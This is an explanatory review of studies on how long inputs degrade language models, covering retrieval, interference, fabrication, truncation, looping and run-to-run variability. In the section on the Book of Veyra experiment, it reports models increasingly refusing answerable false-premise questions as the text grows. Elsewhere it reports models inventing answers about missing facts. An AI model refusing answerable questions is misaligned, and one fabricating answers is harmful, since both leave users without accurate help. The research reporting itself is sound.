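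In work described by Kutomanov, Gong and Zhang found some evidence linking small models' limited memory to spread-out attention. They trained the models from scratch to judge whether each item in a stream matched the one n places earlier, and attention became more spread out as n grew.

The distance between tokens may also matter. Attention doesn't account for word order by itself, so a model needs some way to encode position. Many current models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position in the text. The attention score between two tokens therefore depends on their distance as well as their content, and training mostly on short texts gives a model few examples of large distances.

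### Does the position of a fact still matter?

The best-known finding about long inputs comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, which tested models on answering questions from a set of documents and looking up values in a list. According to Kutomanov, accuracy was highest when the relevant item was at the very beginning or end of the input and noticeably lower when it was in the middle, even for models built to handle long texts.

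For simple lookups, this effect has largely disappeared. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They placed a fact at 11 positions in long texts and found no notable difference between positions. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered all 26 questions about information inserted into a long transcript, at each of seven lengths up to 92% of its context window. Two of the four models that Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested on Balzac also extracted facts almost perfectly across their context windows.

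The Gemini test is too small to rule out a modest effect. At any one length, a model that missed 5% of such questions would still get all 26 right about a quarter of the time. The results also come from questions whose answers are stated plainly in the text, and Hong and colleagues limit their conclusion to that kind of task. Position may still matter when the model has to combine or interpret what it reads.

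### When the question and the answer use different words

Models find a fact more easily when it shares words with the question, because matching words tend to produce high attention scores. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests models without these shared words. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, but the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to connect the museum with the city. The question and the fact stay the same while the surrounding text grows.

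Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. The models did well on texts under 1,000 tokens, so they generally had the knowledge they needed. At 32,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half what they had on short texts. GPT-4o did much better than most, but its score still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

A model's effective context length is the longest input on which it still performs a task reliably, for example by keeping at least 85% of its short-text score. By that threshold, ten of the 13 models had an effective context length below 4,000 tokens on this test, a small fraction of their context windows.

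All 13 models are now old, but *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a similar decline in two small open models. The table compares their accuracy on NoLiMa and on a more ordinary test of answering questions from documents.

| Test and model | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
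| NoLiMa, Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Document questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Document questions, Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

The same increase in length reduced accuracy far more on NoLiMa, though both models already scored poorly on it at 4,000 tokens. Adjusting the position encoding to suit the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on NoLiMa from 28.5% to 46.1%, which suggests that the way models encode distance is part of the problem. Even with this adjustment, accuracy fell by almost half between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens.

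Automatically shortening the text made the results worse. LLMLingua-2, a program that compresses a prompt by deleting words it rates as unimportant, lowered the same average to 19.7%. Compression doesn't help if it also deletes words needed for the task.

NoLiMa tests two things at once, because most of its questions (72.4%, according to Hong and colleagues) also require outside knowledge. In their own experiment, Hong and colleagues varied only how closely the answer resembled the question. For the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", for example, they wrote eight versions of the sentence containing the answer, some closer to the question's wording than others, and tested each at eight input lengths.

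The better models could answer from every version when the text was short. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for versions less similar to the question. Each question and answer stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the decline. Hong and colleagues work for Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications and so has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable. They have published the code to repeat the tests.

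### Length without a search

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, made the necessary information as easy to find as they could. They split short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming into the question and the information needed to answer it. They put the information in one block at the beginning of the input, the question at the end, and filler text in between.

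They separately tested whether the models could recite each problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower.

The essays used as filler in this test might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. One problem gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then answered that x3 couldn't be found because the value of x2 was missing.

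Finally, they blocked attention to the filler altogether. The filler tokens then had no weight, and the only difference from the short problem was the distance between the information and the question. Accuracy still fell:

| Model and task | No gap | Gap of 3,750 tokens | Gap of 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding three numbers from a list | 97.0% | 86.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama, school mathematics | 86.1% | 84.4% | 66.5% |
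| Llama, multiple choice | 62.8% | 51.5% | 41.7% |
| Llama, programming | 57.3% | 51.8% | 7.3% |
| Mistral, adding three numbers from a list | 66.0% | 61.0% | 32.0% |
| Mistral, school mathematics | 64.5% | 62.4% | 49.4% |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 53.8% | 49.1% | 42.0% |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8% | 27.5% | 26.9% |

Dilution can't explain these losses, because blocked tokens take no attention weight from the others. Distance is the obvious remaining explanation, and Du and colleagues suggest that its effect reflects a positional bias that models acquire in training. But blocking may also lower scores itself, since it creates a gap unlike anything in ordinary text. On the programming task, Llama lost 50 points with blocked filler but only about 19 with visible spaces.

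Distance can't be the whole explanation either. When Du and colleagues put the information right next to the question and added 30,000 spaces before both, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. The spaces could take attention weight, so dilution may have contributed.

Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy than the small Llama and Mistral models. With 30,000 spaces between the information and the question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 3 on programming, 1 on multiple choice and none on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics and lost between 2 and 4 on programming and multiple choice. The figures for Claude are identical for two tasks, which looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored. Du and colleagues didn't check whether the commercial models could recite the problems, so some of these models' losses may come from failing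 to find the information.

One remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant information, then give it a new prompt containing only the copied text and the question. This raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7% when the original input was about 26,000 tokens. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points from the same method on a test of answering questions from documents.

Newer models can also find information without using it correctly. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tested whether models could repeat information from far back in a text, and whether they could use it to interpret an expression that would normally mean something else. In tests near their practical limits, up to a million tokens, the models repeated the information perfectly but interpreted the expression correctly only 86% to 94% of the time. Length may not be the cause, since DeepSeek V4 Flash did no worse at a million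 tokens than at 512,000.

### Interference from similar entries

In the dilution example, each irrelevant token scored 8 below the relevant one. A second token that scored as high as the relevant one would take as much weight as about 2,980 (e⁸) irrelevant tokens. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens in the input, adding this second token would cut the relevant token's weight from 0.75 to 0.43. The formula therefore predicts that a few tokens with scores close to the relevant one's can reduce its weight as much as thousands of irrelevant tokens.

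The competing information is often outdated. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun gave more than 35 models a stream of entries that repeatedly changed the values of 46 labels. The entry for "visual art" might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, and the model had to report the latest value of every label. Accuracy fell towards zero as the number of updates per label rose from 3 to 400, dropping by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same label.

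Telling the models to forget the earlier entries barely helped, and reasoning models generally did no better than ordinary ones. Larger models resisted interference better, but a larger context window didn't help. Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, so these results don't cover models released since then.

Adding updates also makes the input longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the length of the stream fixed and varied how many of the 46 labels the model had to report. Accuracy fell in much the same way. Kutomanov notes, for instance, that Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two labels to below 5% with 46.

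This shows that length can't be the only cause. But the number of outdated entries in the stream was also fixed, so the test measures how much tracking more items hurts performance, not how much adding outdated entries does.

*Needle Threading* (2024) found nearly the opposite when models looked up between 1 and 25 values in a long list. The list's length mattered far more than the number of values looked up, which had very little effect on the stronger models. The results may differ because each item in this list had only one value, so models could not confuse an old value with the current one. Tracking many items may be difficult mainly when each item has several values. The two studies used different models and materials, so this explanation remains untested.

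A more direct test keeps the amount of text fixed and changes its content. *UNREAL* (2026) did this with NoLiMa by always including the passage with the answer and varying the passages around it. Passages that a search system had selected as relevant did more harm than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the number of passages.

Hong and colleagues also found that one misleading sentence lowered accuracy, and that four lowered it further. For the question about the college classmate's advice, one such sentence described advice from a college professor.

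The effect is sometimes less clear. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compared different kinds of surrounding records at similar lengths. Claude's accuracy was 11 points lower when the other records had the same format as the target. GPT-4.1's was 3 points lower, which could be chance. Records with nearly identical names didn't clearly lower accuracy in any of the three models tested. When GPT-4.1 made a mistake, it cited the right record but took the wrong answer from it.

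Results from *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, a benchmark built from 2,000 conversations, are consistent with Wang and Sun's. Models did well without interfering information but struggled when they had to disregard it. Models with better memory weren't necessarily better at disregarding it.

### How much of the problem remains

Current models accept very long inputs. Artificial Analysis lists a context window of a million tokens for both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra (the latter in *GPT-6 Astra (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*). But the NoLiMa results show that a model's context window can be much larger than the amount of text it can use reliably.

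None of the experiments above tested the Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families, so they don't show how much degradation remains in the leading models. Overall rankings don't show this either. The index that Artificial Analysis used for GPT-6 Astra included a test of reasoning over long texts, but combined it with eight other tests into a single score. The later version used for Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't include that test.

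The evidence is more encouraging for simple lookups, where the recent models in Eliav's experiment still recalled facts well at 64,000 tokens. For harder tasks, the recent evidence of steep decline comes from small open models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 already declined much less than small models in the experiment by Du and colleagues. The leading models of 2026 probably decline even less, but that is an extrapolation.

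### What carries over to instructions

Most prompts people write by hand are a few hundred to a few thousand tokens long. A recent model that can find a fact among 64,000 tokens should have little trouble finding an instruction among 3,000. In the simple formula, a token that holds half the weight among 64,000 others would hold about 96% among 3,000. Dilution is therefore a weak reason not to add another page of instructions.

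A few thousand tokens can still lower the scores of older or smaller models when the task requires inference. Most of the models in the NoLiMa test had dropped below 85% of their short-text scores by 4,000 tokens, and Llama lost 11 points on multiple-choice questions with a gap of only 3,750 tokens.

Interference is more relevant to instructions. A prompt with 80 rules contains many similar items, and the model has to apply all of them in the same answer. This is more like reporting the latest value of 46 labels than finding one fact. When a later instruction replaces an earlier one, the earlier one also becomes an outdated entry. Telling models to forget old entries barely worked, so deleting the old instruction is probably safer than adding a sentence that cancels it.

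A short instruction can also lose its effect when a long conversation follows it. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) tested GPT-4o with about 32,000 tokens of earlier material. Unrelated text did not affect its accuracy, but accuracy fell to 71% of normal when the material was a series of questions and answers on other subjects and the task description appeared only at the top. Repeating the description restored normal accuracy. For GPT-4o mini, accuracy was 42% of normal with the description only at the top and 93% when it was repeated.

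Kutomanov describes similar results for formatting rules. In the MMMT-IF experiment, models received up to six rules over as many as 20 turns, and repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised adherence by 22.3 points on average. In the SEQUOR experiment, models had to keep following instructions for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last when there was one instruction, and by more than 38% when there were several.

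## Does a longer input make models invent, refuse or stop short?

A longer input can make models invent answers, refuse questions or stop short, depending on the model and the question. In the largest study, most openly available models invented more answers about missing information as the documents grew. In another, five models invented nothing at any length but increasingly refused questions that could be answered from the text. Long inputs also leave less room for the answer, and they make some models repeat themselves until the software cuts them off.

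### Fabrication in business documents

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 openly available models on documents included in the prompt. All 35 received about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also received 128,000, and 11 also received 200,000. The study used 172 billion tokens in total.

Roig (2025) describes the method, called RIKER, in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. A program fills a database with invented people, companies and properties, then uses templates to turn the records into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The documents are connected, so the agent who closed a lease may also have written a field report. Because the facts in the documents come from the database, a program can check every answer against it without help from a person or another model.

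Two kinds of question test for fabrication. One asks about a person or company with a plausible name that the program left out of all the documents, and the correct reply is "Unknown". The other asks for a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause, and the correct reply is "N/A".

Roig ran every model eight times at each of four temperatures. These are some of the lowest fabrication rates that models achieved at any temperature:

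| Model | 32K tokens | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |

Fabrication rates depended more on the model than on the input length. At 32,000 tokens, they ranged from 1.2% to 78%, with a median of about 25%. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 of the 26 models, and the median change was an increase of about 4 percentage points. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more than they did at 32,000, by a median of about 10 percentage points.

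How well a model found facts did not reliably predict how often it invented answers. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of ordinary questions about a single document correctly. But Llama invented answers to 50% of the questions about missing information, and GLM to 3%.

Roig emphasises that none of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%, but only one of the five models with rates below 10% at 128,000 tokens was among them. That model, Qwen3 Next, exceeded the threshold by a quarter of a percentage point. Roig left out models that didn't natively support the longer input, so the result doesn't show what GLM 4.5 would do with a larger context window.

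The questions may also account for some of the increase. In the earlier RIKER study, each length had its own documents and questions, and 11 of the 24 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens fabricated less at the longer length. Qwen3 Next's rate fell from 40.9% to 9.6%, then rose to 15.2% at 200,000 tokens. Roig attributes the 40.9% to a small sample, since only about 11 questions at 32,000 tokens tested for fabrication. In the later study, which asked more questions, the same model's best rate at 32,000 tokens was 7.0%.

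A larger sample does not solve this problem if the questions differ between lengths. When Roig asked Qwen3 Next four new sets of questions about the same 128,000-token documents, the model's fabrication rate was 19.9% instead of 9.6%. A harder set of questions could raise most models' rates at once, so a 4-point increase is weak evidence about length even when many models share it. The collapse of GLM 4.6 is too large for harder questions to explain, and it happened in both studies.

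### Refusal in a fictional reference work

Eliav used a different kind of text, the Book of Veyra, which is a reference work about a fictional universe. A program generated 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, with names made from random syllables. Entries of the same type have the same attributes, such as a guild's founding year, headquarters and number of members. Eliav cut the text to six lengths, from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and presented it in the four formats used for the lists of rules: Markdown, plain lines, prose and tables.

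The models answered three kinds of question:

- Recall questions asked for a stated fact, such as the name of the star in the Flasb system.
- False-premise questions gave a wrong value and asked whether it was right. One described the star of Flasb as 500 thousand kilometres wide, when the text gave 412.
- Absent-fact questions asked for something the text never stated about an entry.

At each length and in each format, Eliav asked 20 questions of each kind, three times each. None of the 5,760 answers to absent-fact questions contained an invention. The models also rarely accepted a false value. The worst combination of model, length and format did so in 5 of 60 answers. But refusals to answer the false-premise questions rose sharply:

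| Model | 2K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

Refusals rose unevenly as the text got longer. Eliav asked new questions at each length, but also repeated the same 20 questions from the shortest text at every longer length. Refusals rose on those too, so the change of questions doesn't explain the rise.

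Failing to find the fact doesn't fully explain the refusals either. Every model answered 98–100% of the recall questions correctly in every format at lengths up to 64,000 tokens. Yet at 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku refused 70% of the false-premise questions, which also required finding a single fact. Eliav suggests that training may have penalised confident wrong answers so heavily that models decline when unsure. Testing this would require comparing a model before and after that training.

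Above 64,000 tokens, recall depended on the model and the format. The table shows the share of recall questions answered correctly:

| Model and length | Markdown | Plain lines | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128K | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256K | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512K | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini Flash, 256K | 90.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
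| Gemini Flash, 512K | 100% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% |

No format was reliably best. Plain lines are the most compact, taking about 94,000 tokens for facts that take 128,000 as tables, but Claude Haiku did far worse with plain lines. Each figure comes from only 20 different questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. For instance, Gemini Flash's apparent improvement with Markdown between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens disappeared on the repeated questions.

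Refusals also lowered recall. When Claude Sonnet 5 was given 512,000 tokens of Markdown, three-quarters of its wrong answers to recall questions were replies that there was insufficient information.

### Why the studies disagree about fabrication

Scoring doesn't fully explain the conflict. Eliav counted any refusal as a correct answer to an absent-fact question, which weakens the result for the longest texts, where refusals were common. But with 2,000 tokens, Claude Haiku invented nothing, and it wasn't refusing indiscriminately, because it answered nearly all the recall questions correctly and refused none of the false-premise ones.

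Roig also accepted "Unknown" and "N/A" as correct, so both studies gave models credit for declining to answer. Scoring could still explain a small part of the gap, because Roig's fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong. A reply of "0" for a missing pet deposit would presumably count as fabrication.

Differences between the models probably matter too. Roig tested only openly available models, while three of Eliav's five were commercial. But Eliav's other two, both openly available Qwen models, also invented nothing, whereas the best Qwen model Roig tested invented 7% of answers at 32,000 tokens. This comparison isn't conclusive because the Qwen versions probably differ.

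The evidence on Claude Haiku 4.5 is better, because other researchers have tested it on different texts. It invented nothing in one test, but in the Balzac experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili found that it fabricated answers to 17% of the questions about absent information, averaged over all lengths, and 22% when the text filled its window of about 175,000 tokens.

That experiment also suggests that longer inputs reduce models' ability to extract facts more than their faithfulness when facts are missing. At the longest input, Claude Haiku scored 11 points below its average for extracting facts and 5 points below its average for faithfulness. For ChatGPT-5-mini, the drops were 7 points and 1 point.

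A third result comes from *ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026), which turned real hospital records into dialogues between patients and clinicians, then asked models 1,500 questions whose answers weren't in the records. The table shows how often each model answered anyway.

| Model | Last visit only | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 25% |
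| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12% | 30% |

All four models answered more of these questions when they had the full history. Length may not be the only cause, because a full history also contains more results from similar tests on other dates, which can mislead a model too.

The exact rates are uncertain because the scoring program seems to have missed some refusals. It recorded none for Claude Haiku on the unanswerable questions. But when Wang and colleagues gave the model no record at all, it got 1% of the four-option questions right, while guessing would give about 25%, so it had evidently declined to choose.

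The type of question may explain part of the conflict. Eliav asked only about missing details of things the text described, while Roig also asked about people and companies that didn't exist. Roig gives one rate for both types, so it isn't clear which led to more fabrication. Asking only about missing details doesn't always prevent fabrication, because models answered some of the medical questions about facts missing from a real patient's record.

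The layout of the Book of Veyra is a more promising explanation. Each entry is a short, regular list of attributes, so a model that finds the right entry can detect that the requested attribute is missing. A novel or a patient's history has no such list. The guilds are also invented, so nothing outside the text makes a particular answer about them seem likely, whereas a model's training data includes many leases with pet deposits.

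Prompt wording may also matter. Roig's questions include format instructions such as "Reply with only the number", which could push a model towards giving a number when there isn't one. If Eliav's prompt offered "insufficient information" as a reply, that could have prevented fabrication and encouraged refusals, as instructions not to guess did for some models. Neither paper includes the full prompt, though Eliav has released the test code.

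The results from Claude Haiku suggest that the text and the questions explain much of the conflict. To confirm this, someone would have to run both tests on the same models with the same instructions.

### Answers that end too soon

An answer can also stop short because the model runs out of tokens. The input and output normally share the context window, so a prompt of 190,000 tokens in a window of 200,000 leaves at most 10,000 for the reply. Developers and providers often set a separate, lower limit on output. When the model reaches either limit, the software stops it, even mid-sentence.

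A reasoning model's internal reasoning counts as output, so the model can reach its output limit before it starts the visible answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro often did this with very long keyword lists.

Dasu and colleagues saw this happen with short prompts in their benchmark of impossible programming requests. With a limit of 16,384 output tokens, the reasoning model MiniMax-M3 gave no answer to 28 of 361 prompts, and MiniMax-M2.7 gave none to 10. The models produced long, coherent reasoning rather than repeated text, and in several cases the output had just introduced the final response when the tokens ran out.

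Most of these prompts asked for something theoretically impossible, but eight of MiniMax-M3's 28 were ordinary tasks with a solution. When Dasu and colleagues raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, MiniMax-M3 finished 23 of the 28, using at most 45,977 tokens on each. On the other five, it reached the new limit without giving an answer. The prompts were a sentence or two long, so the difficulty of the task caused the problem, not the length of the input. A long document would make the problem worse by leaving less of the context window for reasoning.

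Long inputs can also cause a different failure, in which the model repeats itself without end. Roig counted every answer that reached the output limit as a loop. At 32,000 tokens, most models had almost none. At greater lengths loops became more common, especially at a temperature of 0:

| Model and input length | Loops at temperature 0 | Loops at temperature 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.59% | 0.05% | 48 |
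| GLM 4.6, 200K | 4.64% | 0.14% | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 14.05% | 2.05% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200K | 4.80% | 1.82% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, 200K | 13.29% | 8.44% | 1.6 |

At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so it can get stuck in a loop if the most probable continuation is to repeat the last passage. At a higher temperature, it sometimes picks a different token, which can break the loop.

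The ratio of 48 is so large mainly because loops were rare at the higher temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 would prevent loops in about 2.5 of every 100 answers from GLM 4.7 and in 12 of every 100 from Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama's ratio is only 6.9.

Reaching the output limit doesn't prove that a model was looping, as the MiniMax deliberations show. The effect of temperature suggests that many of Roig's cases were real loops, since a little randomness is more likely to end a repetition than to end a coherent argument. The limits were also generous, ranging from 25,000 to more than 100,000 tokens in the earlier study.

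In that study, cut-off answers were rare when the model had to find one fact or recognise that it was missing, but common when it had to count, compare or list items across many documents. On those harder-hit questions, the share of cut-off answers from a small Qwen3 model rose from 0.3% at 32,000 tokens to 11.3% at 128,000 and 37.0% at 200,000. Three larger models, including Mistral Large 3, had none at any length.

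Raising the temperature can reduce the number of cut-off answers but also lower accuracy. When Roig raised it from 0.4 to 1 for GLM 4.6 at 200,000 tokens, cut-off answers fell from 184 to 4, but overall accuracy dropped from 37% to 27%.

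## Does detail make answers more repeatable?

Detail can make answers more repeatable if the prompt would otherwise leave the task or the allowed answers unclear. It can't guarantee the same answer twice, and adding requirements to a prompt that is already clear can make the model succeed less reliably. A model may also give the same wrong answer every time.

Answers can repeat, or fail to, in three situations:

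- Across runs, a user sends the same prompt to the same model again.
- Across rewordings, the prompt asks for the same thing in different words.
- Across versions, the prompt stays the same but the provider updates the model.

Detail could plausibly help with all of these. Ruling out alternative answers should reduce variation between runs, and stating the task should make the exact wording matter less. A stated requirement also doesn't depend on the model's default behaviour, which an update may change. But some of the variation between runs comes from the computer's arithmetic, which the prompt can't affect.

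### Repeated runs at temperature 0

Most variation between runs is deliberate. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The software divides each logit by the temperature, then converts the results into probabilities with the same softmax formula that attention uses. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the leading token's probability from 67% to 87%. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the leading token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. This setting can also make a model loop endlessly on long inputs.

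Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding loses the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A model's logits come from very long sums, which the software splits up differently depending on how many users' requests the provider is processing together in a batch. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits from one moment to the next. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the more common explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, because the same multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row on the same chip.

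The differences are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost equally likely, but every later token depends on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed.

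When the software added the numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. With this fix, a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the use of the same approach in SGLang, another program for running models.

Adding detail to a prompt does not remove this source of variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's token probabilities fluctuated over two weeks even when the whole prompt was the letter "x". It notes that, besides batching, variation may come from a provider sending successive requests to different processors.

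Detail can affect how often these fluctuations change the answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which compared several chips, batch sizes and models, concludes that the fluctuations matter less when the model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and when the answer is short. Answers to a request for Feynman's year of birth should therefore vary less than answers to an open request about his life. But a detailed prompt may call for a longer answer. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of departing from a reference answer, a 100-token answer would match it 90% of the time and a 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time.

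Reports differ on how much accuracy varies between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5, which doesn't let users set the temperature, on the same 43 software requirements. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, although the number of valid test cases changed for ten of the requirements.

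### Rewording a prompt that barely states the task

According to Eliav, Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changes to spacing, separators and capital letters could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. This result is often cited as evidence that models are unpredictable. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that much of the sensitivity in such studies comes from prompts that never state the task.

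The study compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts on each of three tasks. A minimal prompt contained the text to classify but no instructions, while an instruction prompt stated the task and listed the permitted answers. The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive or negative (SST2), sorting news stories into four topics (AG News) and answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU).

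The table gives average accuracy over the ten prompts, with the standard deviation in brackets. A smaller standard deviation means the choice of prompt affected the score less. The models are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Each model's answer was the permitted label with the highest probability of coming next.

| Model and task | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
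|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, exam questions | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| LLaMA-2-13B, exam questions | 37.6% (12.3) | 41.6% (2.2) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, film reviews | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, film reviews | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| LLaMA-2-13B, news topics | 60.5% (7.6) | 49.4% (3.8) |

On the exam questions, a short instruction almost eliminated the effect of wording. But on the news stories, instruction prompts lowered the accuracy of all three base models. Pecher and colleagues suspect that the dataset and the models partly caused the drop. LLaMA-2's scores on that task became more consistent as they got worse, so a smaller spread isn't an improvement in itself.

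The scores for written answers show the same pattern. When a program searched LLaMA-3.1's text for a label, the minimal prompts for film reviews scored 4.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.6, while the instruction prompts scored 72.7%, with a standard deviation of 21.3. The minimal prompts had consistent scores because nearly all of them failed. The model often wrote more text about the film instead of giving a verdict.

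The logits help explain why minimal prompts are so sensitive. Pecher and colleagues found that the permitted labels often had probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, far below those of many irrelevant tokens. When the probabilities are this small, a slight change in wording can change which label is most probable. For film reviews, the instruction prompts raised LLaMA-3.1's average probability for "negative" from 0.6% to 23% and for "positive" from 1.9% to 30%.

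Within each set of prompts, those that gave the labels above-average probabilities were more accurate. But this can't explain the reversal on news stories, where instruction prompts raised the label probabilities enormously but accuracy fell.

To see where the problem arises inside the model, Pecher and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the activity of each layer. Probes on the middle layers usually classified the texts well even with minimal prompts, but accuracy dropped in the final layers. This suggests that the models contained the information needed for the right label but did not use it to produce that label. It is weaker evidence that the models understood the task, because the probes had learned the task from labelled examples.

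Adding two examples for each topic to minimal prompts also helped. LLaMA-2's accuracy on news stories rose from 60.5% to 76.8%, and the standard deviation fell from 7.6 to 1.3. Adding examples to instruction prompts left accuracy at 49.4% and the label probabilities almost exactly the same. Extra text would normally change those probabilities, so this comparison may contain an error.

This study supports adding a sentence that states the task and the permitted answers, but it didn't test whether adding to an already long list of requirements would help. The models were old and small (3 to 13 billion parameters), and the tasks needed only a label. GPT-4o wrote some of the instruction prompts using existing ones as examples. If these were more alike than the minimal prompts, that alone would reduce the spread.

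Newer models may also be less sensitive to layout, since the format of the rules made little difference to four of the five models that Eliav tested. Those prompts stated their task clearly, so better models and better prompts could both have reduced the effect of format.

### Stable scores can hide changing answers

A standard deviation of 0.6 means the score hardly changed between prompts, but different prompts may have got different questions right. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where prompts with similar overall accuracy produce different answers to individual questions.

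One study tested 16 models on eight sets of questions, changing the order of the answer options or examples, or paraphrasing the text. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% with a standard deviation below half a point. Yet it changed its answer to 60.5% of the questions at least once. Its score stayed stable because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its answer to only 31.0% of the questions.

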